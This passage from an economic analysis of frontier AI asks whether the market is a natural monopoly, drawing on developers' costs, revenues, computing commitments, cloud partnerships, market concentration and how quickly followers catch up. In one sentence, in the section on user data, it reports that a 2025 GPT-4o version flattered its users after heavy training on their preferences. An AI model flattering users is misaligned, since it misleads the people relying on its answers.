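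Researchers' pay adds to the gap. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Staff pay, including shares, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, and electricity for only 2% to 6%. The estimate left out the cost of acquiring data.

### The cost of serving users

An ordinary software company pays almost nothing when a user clicks a button one more time, but an AI developer has to run expensive chips for every token a model produces. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering, can produce thousands of tokens that the user never reads. An agent, which carries out a task in many steps, can run for hours. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, a 500-token answer costs the customer 2 cents and a job that takes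 2 million tokens costs $80. Anthropic's cost is lower than the price, but it also rises with the number of tokens.

Longer reasoning often gives better answers, so a developer can improve quality by spending more on each question as well as on training. But Sutton's result requires quality to come from fixed spending. To the extent that quality comes from the computing done for each question, a developer with few customers can offer it too and charge them for it.

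Evidence is mixed on whether serving users is taking a larger share of costs. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI, after devoting a higher share to research in 2024. At Anthropic, the share of computing spending that went to serving users seems to have fallen. It was about 40% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it was less than a third of the $8.9 billion spent on computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

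Anthropic's serving costs fell even more steeply relative to sales, from 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 to below 19 cents in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure uses revenue of $16.286 billion, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Part of the fall may come from different definitions, since Epoch AI worked out the 2025 figure from a reported profit margin. But customers were evidently willing to pay much more for the newer models than it cost to run them. Anthropic's revenue in that period was more than five times what it spent on computing to serve users, whereas Jack Henry's revenue from core systems is 2.5 times its direct cost.

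Developers have marginal costs besides computing. Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which keep part of the price. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue and records the cloud company's part under sales and marketing. Reasoning models and agents weaken the comparison with ordinary software, but a developer's fixed costs are still large relative to its marginal costs, as premise 4 requires.

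### How fast costs have risen

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models, each among the ten trained with the most computing power at the time of its release. They calculated the cost of each model's final training run as the value its chips lost during the run, plus electricity. By this measure, the cost of a frontier run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the most expensive at $40 million. If the trend continued, a frontier run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

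Developers' total spending on computing has risen faster. Anthropic's has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include the computing used to serve users, so they can't be compared directly with the cost of a training run. But spending on research computing has also grown quickly. OpenAI's rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic spent more on it in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

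Computing has become cheaper over the same period, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that use has grown faster than its cost has fallen, so total spending keeps rising.

### OpenAI's loss and Anthropic's profit

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. That excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's report (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). Revenue grew by nearly half in three months, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09, although the total loss rose.

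Anthropic did much better. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company had third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which would be a profit of about $1.8 billion. Its headline loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year came from an accounting rule that required it to revalue notes that convert into shares when the shares rose. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

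OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues aren't fully comparable. In October, OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Axios reported that the higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. This difference doesn't explain why one company makes a large loss and the other a profit, because Anthropic still deducts the partners' share as a cost.

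So frontier development does not have to involve large losses. But Anthropic's margin is thin and depends on revenue keeping up with computing costs, which rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to nearly 60% in the third.

### Who pays for the data centres

Developers rent most of the hardware, which can greatly reduce their upfront costs. In 2024 OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing hardware and rented what it used from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. By Cottier and colleagues' figures, the hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the $40 million they attributed to the training run itself. Renting by the hour typically costs about twice as much as their method implies, but that would still be only a tenth of the purchase price. Small banks also avoid a large upfront cost by renting their core systems.

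The cost of building frontier AI falls mainly on the largest technology companies. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together they plan to spend about $740 billion, up from roughly $410 billion in 2025. These four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. Those commitments include leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

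Much of this capacity is used for things other than training frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve customers. Data centre owners can therefore spread their costs over far more work than any one developer could bring them.

Forecasts of when funding for frontier AI would run out have fared badly. Soon after the release of GPT-4.5, tmychow estimated in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that a frontier training run in 2028 would cost about $19 billion. If a run lasts three months and a data centre four years, the run uses a sixteenth of the data centre's life, so the whole centre would cost about $304 billion, or $152 billion on more favourable assumptions. The essay calculated that even the lower figure would use up all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow. Microsoft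 plans to spend more than that on capital projects in 2026 alone, although this spending covers much more than one data centre.

### From renting by the hour to long contracts

Renting turns a fixed cost into a marginal one only if the customer can stop renting. A developer that needs a large share of the world's newest chips usually has to promise to pay for them years ahead. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed $542 billion to $567 billion under contracts lasting one to 20 years. She also reports five-year leases worth $125.2 billion and deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX. If these are additional, the total is about $800 billion, the figure Mowshowitz gives, which is about twelve years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

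Small banks face a milder version of this because their core contracts require minimum payments. Anthropic's commitments make rented computing a fixed cost again, and a sunk one unless the company can transfer the capacity to someone else.

Cloud companies get more from AI developers than payment for computing. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity, rights to a share of revenue, and some rights of consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. FTC staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch cloud companies, limit other developers' access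 to computing, and give the partners sensitive information that their rivals lacked.

The exclusive terms have since loosened. Microsoft was at first OpenAI's only cloud supplier. In January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead, and in October 2025 it gave that up too. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept a stake of about 27%. OpenAI can now add other suppliers, but it is still committed to buying from Microsoft.

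Anthropic spreads its purchases more widely. Parekh's October summary of its draft filing lists $111 billion for Google Cloud, $110 billion for Amazon, $31 billion for Microsoft and more than $160 billion for chips from Broadcom. Anthropic has also built software that moves work between four makes of chip. But the three cloud companies that supply it are also its investors, competitors and customers. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own computing needs first and learn about Anthropic's business from what it buys.

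In April 2026 Amazon promised to invest another $25 billion in Anthropic, according to the investment firm InterCapital. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its "strategic business partners" mostly hold shares without voting rights. The suppliers' power over Anthropic therefore comes mainly from its need for computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold nearly 75% of the market for rented computing infrastructure, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti in *Big techs' AI empire*, and they charge customers more to move data out than the transfer costs the providers.

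Anthropic is leasing data centres that outside partners build and manage. This reduces its dependence on competitors but requires more money up front, some of it from its suppliers. Broadcom could provide up to $42 billion of financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion.

### How long the spending lasts

A vendor of core banking systems has to keep improving its software, but it can still earn fees from code it wrote a decade ago because banks rarely change provider.

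An AI model earns most of its money within months. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). tmychow found a similar pattern across the wider market in earlier usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. A typical model stayed among the five most used for three weeks. Customers often leave an old model for a newer one from the same company, so the developer may keep the sale, but it has had to pay for two models.

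Chips last longer than models but not nearly as long as buildings. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses 28% of its value each year as better ones appear, so it is worth about a quarter of its original price after four years. Data centre owners will lose less than this if older chips stay useful for longer.

Some research spending also benefits later models, because developers can reuse training environments, data and knowledge of what failed. The final training run is harder to reuse, but it makes up the smaller part of the cost. Knowledge from the research also spreads to rivals, however, when researchers change jobs or publish.

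### Paying again every year

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems each cost $10 billion to build. If the first lasts ten years, its owner must recover $1 billion a year. If the second lasts one year, its owner must recover all $10 billion in that year and then pay for a replacement.

A newcomer to the second market needs investors who will pay for several rounds, since a good first model earns little once better ones appear. Chip manufacturing went through a similar contest as each generation of factory became more expensive. In the early 2000s, 26 companies made 130-nanometre chips, according to tmychow. By 2020, only three made 7-nanometre chips.

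The same short life makes the leader's position less secure. A leading AI developer that trains a poor model can lose sales within months, whereas a core provider that falls behind keeps most of its clients for years. The developer's commitments for chips and data centres stay the same even if its sales fall.

Suppose such a developer has annual revenue of $60 billion, pays $10 billion for the computing that serves its users, and has $45 billion of fixed costs. Its profit is $5 billion. If a better rival takes a third of its sales, revenue falls to $40 billion and serving costs fall to $6.7 billion, so it loses $11.7 billion. If all its costs had fallen in proportion to sales, it would still have made a profit of $3.3 billion.

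A developer in trouble can rent out computing capacity it doesn't need. SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, is renting its Nvidia chips to Anthropic under the contracts worth up to $120.5 billion. Parekh reports that SpaceX's AI business brought the company its first profit since going public. Commitments to buy computing are therefore less risky when demand is high. If demand fell across the industry, many developers would have spare capacity at once and few companies would want to rent it.

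### What a bust would do

The Bank of England warned in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters, the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that then spends $8 billion of it on the cloud company's services. The cloud company's sales rise, but partly with its own money. If the developer failed, the cloud company would lose both its investment and a customer.

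Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks such a collapse could make the industry more concentrated. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he argues that dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first, and he compares AI with the railways. After the financial panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of American track went into receivership, and bankers such as J.P. Morgan combined many of them into larger systems.

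More recently, the bank rescues of 2008 let JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo take over very large competitors. The railways and the banks could grow this way without a technological advantage because they had money when others had none. In AI, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, while OpenAI's losses make it more dependent on investors' patience. The big technology companies have other businesses to support them, though Alphabet and Meta would enter a downturn already short of free cash flow.

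A bust could also help newcomers, because they could buy bankrupt companies' chips cheaply. But these chips would be well behind the newest ones within a few years, whereas railway track bought at a discount in the 1890s could carry trains for decades. A newcomer would therefore have to become profitable quickly or raise the money for the next generation of chips.

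## Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

A bust could leave AI with fewer developers, but some economists and lawyers expect the number to shrink even without one. They think frontier AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more could. If it is, competition between developers wastes money and is unlikely to last.

### The cost test

Write C(Q) for the lowest cost at which a single firm can produce an output of Q. The market is a natural monopoly if

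C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for every way of dividing Q between two firms, where Q1 and Q2 are the two firms' outputs. Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $10 billion a year to develop and $1 per unit of work to run, and that customers want 20 billion units a year. One developer could supply them for $30 billion. Two developers would spend $40 billion in total, however they divided the customers, because each has to pay for its own model. If customers want 200 billion units instead, the totals are $210 billion and $220 billion. The market is a natural monopoly in both cases, but the second developer adds a third to the total cost in the smaller market and less than 5% in the larger one.

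With a constant marginal cost, the inequality holds for any fixed cost, however small, so many markets that nobody worries about pass the test. Several firms can also survive in a market that passes. In the square-root formula, a market with S = 100 and F = 1 holds ten firms, although one firm could serve it for a tenth of the fixed costs. Similarly, one vendor could write core banking software for every American bank, but at least six vendors share the market because their clients pay enough to cover the duplicated costs.

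A market with high fixed costs can also fail to be a natural monopoly if firms run out of capacity. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once the factory is full, a second firm may be able to build another as cheaply as the first firm could. They add that airlines and power plants looked like natural monopolies because of their high fixed costs, but turned out not to be.

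This example fits AI only partly. A data centre has limited capacity, as a factory does, but a model doesn't, since its developer can copy the parameters onto any number of chips. To serve more customers, the first developer needs only another data centre, while a newcomer also needs a model. Chips are scarce, and a developer that expands quickly pays more for them. But the scarcity comes from total demand for computing, so splitting the customers between two developers wouldn't ease it.

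The test also assumes that the firms sell the same thing. Some people find Claude less irritating than ChatGPT, others care more about which model is better at mathematics, and many may be happy to pay for both. With such different preferences, no single model can serve the whole market. But one company could train both models, and the market would still be a natural monopoly if it could do so more cheaply than two companies. It would have to pay for two final training runs, but the models could share much of the research, which costs far more. Differences between models are therefore a weaker argument against a single company than against a single model.

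### The case for concentration

In a 2022 law review article, *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued that the average computing cost per query keeps falling as queries increase. According to Goldstein and Salib, Narechania conceded that developing software is cheap compared with building a power plant and an electric grid, so competition in software wastes less. In 2024 Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued that the cost of training keeps new firms out and urged the government to act before the industry consolidates further.

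In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) made the narrower prediction that only the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, and that competition behind the frontier would be intense. The difference is partly due to money and partly due to hiring. Many engineers can build a model like last year's, but a newcomer who wants to build the best one has to hire people away from the leaders and pay them extra to move. Vipra and Korinek add that a single producer would minimize costs but would have a great deal of market power.

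They were writing when GPT-4 had a clear lead. By the time of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. The best models were also rated very closely. In blind comparisons, users would prefer the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time.

Korinek and Vipra were still worried, but now that the market could tip later, as the markets for social media and other digital platforms had. In many of those markets, firms competed fiercely and lost heavily for years before one or a few were left to collect the profits. As models become more expensive to develop, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But better models also make the market larger, and Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether the market or development costs would grow faster, and so whether Sutton's S/F would rise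 or fall.

Besides economies of scale and scope, they consider three kinds of feedback or inertia:

- Users generate data that the developer can train on, which improves the model and attracts more users.
- Users tend to stay with the product they know.
- A developer with better models can use them to build the next model faster.

Korinek and Vipra think user data matters less for AI than it did for platforms, because it is not the main source of better models. The last mechanism, which they call an intelligence feedback loop, could matter much more. In this loop, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If further progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader would pull further ahead with each model, even if its rivals had as much money and as many users. A developer that keeps its best model for its own engineers would benefit most. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing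 for investors to mean that the company will lose to its rivals without this loop. Companies list many dangers in such filings, so this isn't a forecast, but it suggests that Anthropic takes the loop seriously.

Vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, could also concentrate the market. A cloud company that also sells AI could charge rival developers more for computing or serve them last. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which is its supplier, shareholder and competitor. Microsoft and Google can also put their own AI into the office software that companies already use. Korinek and Vipra point out that integration can also lower prices, because the customer no longer pays a separate markup at each stage.

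### Are fixed costs small beside demand?

Goldstein and Salib object that all this work, along with RAND's 2024 evaluation of natural monopoly conditions, came before DeepSeek showed how cheaply a Chinese developer could come close to the leaders and before reinforcement learning became the main way to improve models. Besides their argument about followers, they say that even at the frontier, fixed costs are not large relative to what customers spend.

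The example uses rough figures for OpenAI. The training run for GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion, serving users costs perhaps $5 billion a year, and revenue is over $10 billion. A fixed cost of $1 billion would not keep many rivals out, but including other research computing raises the fixed cost and weakens that conclusion.

| Per $10 of revenue | Goldstein and Salib's example | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
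|---|---|---|---|
| Computing to serve users | $5.00 | about $7 | under $1.90 |
| Computing for training and research | $1.00 | about $7 | over $3.60 |
| Left for staff, sales and profit | $4.00 | about –$4 | about $4.50 |

The OpenAI column is approximate because it combines actual revenue of $13.07 billion with Epoch AI's figures for computing costs (a projected $9 billion for research and about as much for serving users). After all other costs were included, OpenAI's operating loss was $16 for every $10 of revenue.

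In Goldstein and Salib's example, the fixed cost is a fifth of the cost of serving users. At OpenAI the two costs were about equal, and at Anthropic research computing cost at least twice as much as serving users. A second developer duplicates the fixed cost, so it raises the total by a larger percentage when the fixed cost is large relative to serving costs. With a fixed cost of $1 billion and serving costs of $5 billion, splitting the customers between two developers raises the total from $6 billion to $7 billion, or 17%. With a fixed cost of $9 billion and the same serving costs, the total rises from $14 billion to $23 billion, or 64%.

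A higher fixed cost also reduces the number of developers the market can support. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If two thirds went to research, as in the first half of the year, its research computing costs about $26 billion a year. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI spend around $150 billion a year in total. With that spending, the square-root formula gives 12 firms at a fixed cost of $1 billion and only 2 at $26 billion. Neither number is a forecast, because the formula assumes identical firms and this calculation leaves out Google's customers.

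Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers lose money, but attribute the losses mainly to investment in research and growth, not to unprofitable past models. This reply is weak because a developer that stopped investing could not keep earning much from its existing models for long. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old.

Demand has nevertheless grown enough to cover the larger fixed cost for at least one company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from an amended filing that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, up from the 11% in earlier reports. The adjusted figure excludes pay in shares and a charge for matching employees' donations. With those included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. So Goldstein and Salib are right that high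 fixed costs don't rule out competition, but their figures greatly overstate how many developers could afford to stay at the frontier. Their argument works better for followers, who may not have to repeat the leaders' research.

### User data and the rewards for innovation

Goldstein and Salib give user data less weight than Korinek and Vipra do. They call it irrelevant "to a first approximation", because reinforcement learning depends mainly on good problems and training environments. User data can even do harm. In 2025 a version of GPT-4o flattered its users, partly because OpenAI had trained it too heavily on what they liked.

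User data might become important again as developers train models on work outside the computer. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model learning an electrician's job by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do. But the developer might have to pay the electrician for that data rather than getting it free from a large customer base. The two sides largely agree that user data is no longer central, so it is a weak reason to expect a monopoly. Its reduced importance doesn't weaken the intelligence feedback loop, which depends on a developer's models and not on its users.

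Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power may be useful. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for work on innovation and growth. A company won't pay for research if rivals can copy the result at once and drive its profit to zero, but it may also put in less effort if it has no rivals. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be close to the best balance, with about four leading developers that can earn high profits for a few months before followers catch up.

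This argument fits awkwardly with their claim that fixed costs are small, because a company that spends little on research needs little market power to recover that spending. With research computing at $26 billion a year, the argument that companies need high profits is much more convincing, but so is the worry that few companies can afford to compete.

Their stronger argument is that even leading experts disagree about how to improve AI, so it helps to have several companies betting on different ideas, although most of the bets will fail. C(Q) leaves this benefit out because it measures the cost of producing what is already on sale. One developer could serve today's customers most cheaply and still be a bad choice if it missed a good idea that a rival would have tried.

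### Who leads the market

OpenAI lost its large lead in sales this year. According to figures that Korinek and Vipra cite, ChatGPT took 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, took another 30%, and Google took 7%. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was less than half of OpenAI's. By August, Anthropic's was $65 billion and OpenAI's was just over $40 billion (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Anthropic reported $81 billion as of October 31 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*).

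The fairest comparison counts sales through partners in full for both companies. On that basis, Anthropic's sales are $81 billion and OpenAI's are about $70 billion, or 54% and 46% of their combined total.

If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only sellers, the HHI would be about 5,030. There are other sellers, but their share of the market is hard to establish, partly because Google puts much of its AI into other products. The table gives the HHI for three assumptions about Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share.

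| Combined share of Anthropic and OpenAI | HHI if many small sellers have the rest | HHI if Google has all the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,070 | 4,170 |
| 70% | 2,460 | 3,360 |
| 50% | 1,260 | 3,760 |

Most of these figures are above 2,500, the Department of Justice's threshold for a highly concentrated market in 2019, and all are above New York banking's 1,175. A figure falls below 2,500 only if many small sellers have a sizeable share of customer spending.

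Small sellers do have a sizeable share of the market when it is measured by use instead of money, at least on the model marketplace OpenRouter. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens there in mid-2025, but that models from the four leading American developers handled only 23% by July 2026. Use of those developers' models had still risen in absolute terms. Closed models also cost more, averaging $1.86 per million tokens in 2025, compared with $0.23 for open ones. If those prices still applied, and everything else on the service cost as little as an open model, the four developers would receive about 70% of the spending.

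Concentration matters less among open-weight models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026) calculates an HHI of about 2,020 for requests to selected open-weight models, with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen leading. But any company with enough chips can host these models, so a customer who dislikes DeepSeek's price can buy the same model from another provider.

Surveys of large companies don't establish which AI developer is ahead. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) ranked OpenAI first in January, with about 56% of spending. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, ranked Anthropic first in its own survey. Both firms may have been honest but surveyed different people. The Andreessen Horowitz survey covered 100 executives, whom a contractor chose,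 but not at random. It also left out start-ups that sell AI coding tools, though those start-ups buy a lot of AI.

### Entry and exit

An HHI describes a market at one moment, which is a serious limitation when the leader can change within a year. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) suggests that competition authorities also track how easily firms enter and grow, how often the leaders change, how easily customers switch, and who can get essential inputs.

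The leaders have changed fairly often. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. It had plenty of money and computers then, and had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model at some point. xAI was founded in March 2023 and had a model in the top three 17 months later, which Korinek and Vipra see as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter.

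Others have dropped out. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing played a significant part in these deals, which left the start-ups in existence but removed them as serious rivals.

Entry has probably become harder since then, because the leaders have reserved so much computing. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Nolan reports that capacity bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under Anthropic's long contracts. A newcomer that couldn't credibly promise to buy for years ahead would have to pay the higher price for all its computing. But long contracts are also a burden. Williams (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's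 financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments.

### Prices

Goldstein and Salib cite OpenAI's prices, which fell from $10 per million input tokens for o3 to $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model released in August 2025. The list prices of the best models have risen since. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, more than six times as much as GPT-5 did, but it can also do far more, so a customer may well get more for each dollar.

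Parekh finds that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI have the same score and the same top price, $40 per million output tokens. Identical prices could mean that neither company will risk charging more than the other, or that neither sees much reason to charge less.

Prices are under some pressure. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. That is small relative to its quarterly revenue of $17 billion, and sales still grew by 47%.

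### How easily customers switch

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) uses OpenRouter data to study what happens when a new model appears. Customers adopt it quickly, and its use levels off within weeks. Some new models mostly take customers from competing models, while others mostly attract new use. Many applications use several models at once. Fradkin concludes that models differ enough for developers to keep some power over prices, even though better models keep coming out.

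*State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens from the same service, reaches a similar conclusion. Overall demand responds little to price, since companies with important work pay for the models they trust. Some very cheap models attract few users because they are not quite reliable enough. But the paper also reports that use of other cheap models rose sharply as their prices fell, so demand for models to do simpler work seems quite sensitive to price. This fits a market with a few expensive models for the hardest work and many cheap ones for the rest.

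OpenRouter attracts people who want to be able to switch models, so it is a poor guide to everyone else. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly because they have tested their systems with a particular model. When a developer replaces the model behind its chatbot, the chatbot's users get the new model without changing companies. Their past conversations don't move easily to a competitor, and a flat monthly fee discourages them from paying for a second chatbot.

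Large companies spread their purchases. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 81% were using or testing models from at least three developers. Less than a year earlier, the share was 68%. This gives companies that deploy AI an advantage over banks, which can hardly keep their accounts on two core systems at once. But a company that uses three developers can't necessarily move every task between them. The executives surveyed favoured OpenAI for general chatbots and customer support and Anthropic for software development. Wang and colleagues also think switching costs are rising. When they could, 65% of the companies preferred to buy AI from their existing software suppliers. Microsoft led in office chatbots and coding tools for that reason, although its products have relied heavily on other developers' models.

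### Four possible markets

In *Who Wins AI*, Gahntz (2026) sets out four possible futures that depend on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. Gahntz advises the Economic Democracy Fund, is a fellow at Mozilla, and wants to prevent a few companies from holding power over AI.

| | Little capital needed | Much capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Models are interchangeable | Generic AI: many companies sell cheap models, much like drugs whose patents have expired | Brent Crude AI: models are a commodity like oil, but only a few giant companies can produce them |
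| Models differ | Specialized Frontiers: different developers lead in different fields, often because they have special data | Big AI: each generation needs more computing, data and money, and the largest technology companies dominate |

The natural monopoly debate is mostly about the right-hand column, where fixed costs are high. Narechania's argument depends on high fixed costs, while Goldstein and Salib would put the market as a whole in the left-hand column because followers spend so little. But Anthropic's commitments leave little doubt that competing at the frontier takes a great deal of capital.

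It is less clear whether frontier models are interchangeable. Equal scores and prices suggest they are, but customers choose different models for different work and pay far more for the best ones than for open ones. For now, the frontier looks closer to Big AI, and the large market for models behind the frontier looks something like Generic AI.

Gahntz describes four scenarios and argues that only one, Big AI, would justify the current valuations of the leading developers. If their models became interchangeable but stayed expensive to build, the developers would have to compete on price while owing hundreds of billions of dollars for computing. Some would probably fail or merge, and the survivors could then raise prices unless cheaper models were good enough to replace theirs. Chip makers and data centre owners do well in all four scenarios, so the most lasting concentration may be among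 the developers' suppliers.

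## How quickly followers catch up

Anthropic's commitments show how much it costs to stay at the frontier, but followers, developers that reach a given level of capability later than the leader, may be able to spend far less. If followers can match each new model within months for a fraction of the money, the leader's spending gives it only a short head start, and premise 5 of the argument from banking fails.

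### Why a given capability gets cheaper

Chips improve, so the same calculation costs less each year. Better training methods and data also get more capability out of each calculation. Published research and departing staff let a follower skip some of the leader's experiments. A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which researchers call distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original BERT model's capability and took 3% as much computing to train.

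*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how fast better methods reduce the computing needed to train a model. It compares 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on how well they predict standard collections of text. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: five to 14 months). The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the data end before reinforcement learning became so important.

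*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives the newest estimate, which is similar. It pools four estimates and concludes that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls 2.5-fold each year, or halves every nine months. Its main evidence is how much computing a finished model needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, so the rate may apply better to running models than to training them.

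Other estimates are much higher. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, guessed in February 2026 that the fall was about tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% chance that it was between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that it might be 60-fold, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing so far. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought 60-fold an overestimate, but also thought threefold too low for developers catching up, because it ignores distillation and later stages of training. The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely disclose how much computing they used.

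Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on computing to train a model. The table shows what a follower would pay to match that model later at each of these rates.

| Fall in cost | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | $795m | $632m | $400m | $160m |
| Half every eight months | $771m | $595m | $354m | $125m |
| 10-fold a year | $562m | $316m | $100m | $10m |
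| 60-fold a year | $359m | $129m | $17m | $0.3m |

At any of these rates, a follower two years behind pays much less than the leader. But the best followers are only months behind. Goldstein and Salib cite the eight-month rate in arguing that a model as good as the leader's is cheap to train six months later, yet at that rate it would still cost nearly $600 million. Their claim holds only if the rate is much faster or if followers save in ways the rate leaves out, such as by using distillation and not having to repeat the leader's research.

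The frontier also keeps moving. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose a frontier run costs $1 billion this year and, on the trend that Cottier and colleagues found, $2.4 billion next year. At the eight-month rate, a developer one year behind pays $354 million next year and about $850 million the year after. Each year it pays about a third of what the leader paid a year earlier, but its costs still more than double annually.

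Goldstein and Salib ask readers to imagine nineteenth-century railways if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months. A competitor could have waited a few years and then built a cheap copy of any line. If an AI developer waits, however, many of its customers will by then want a more capable model.

### A tenth of the computing

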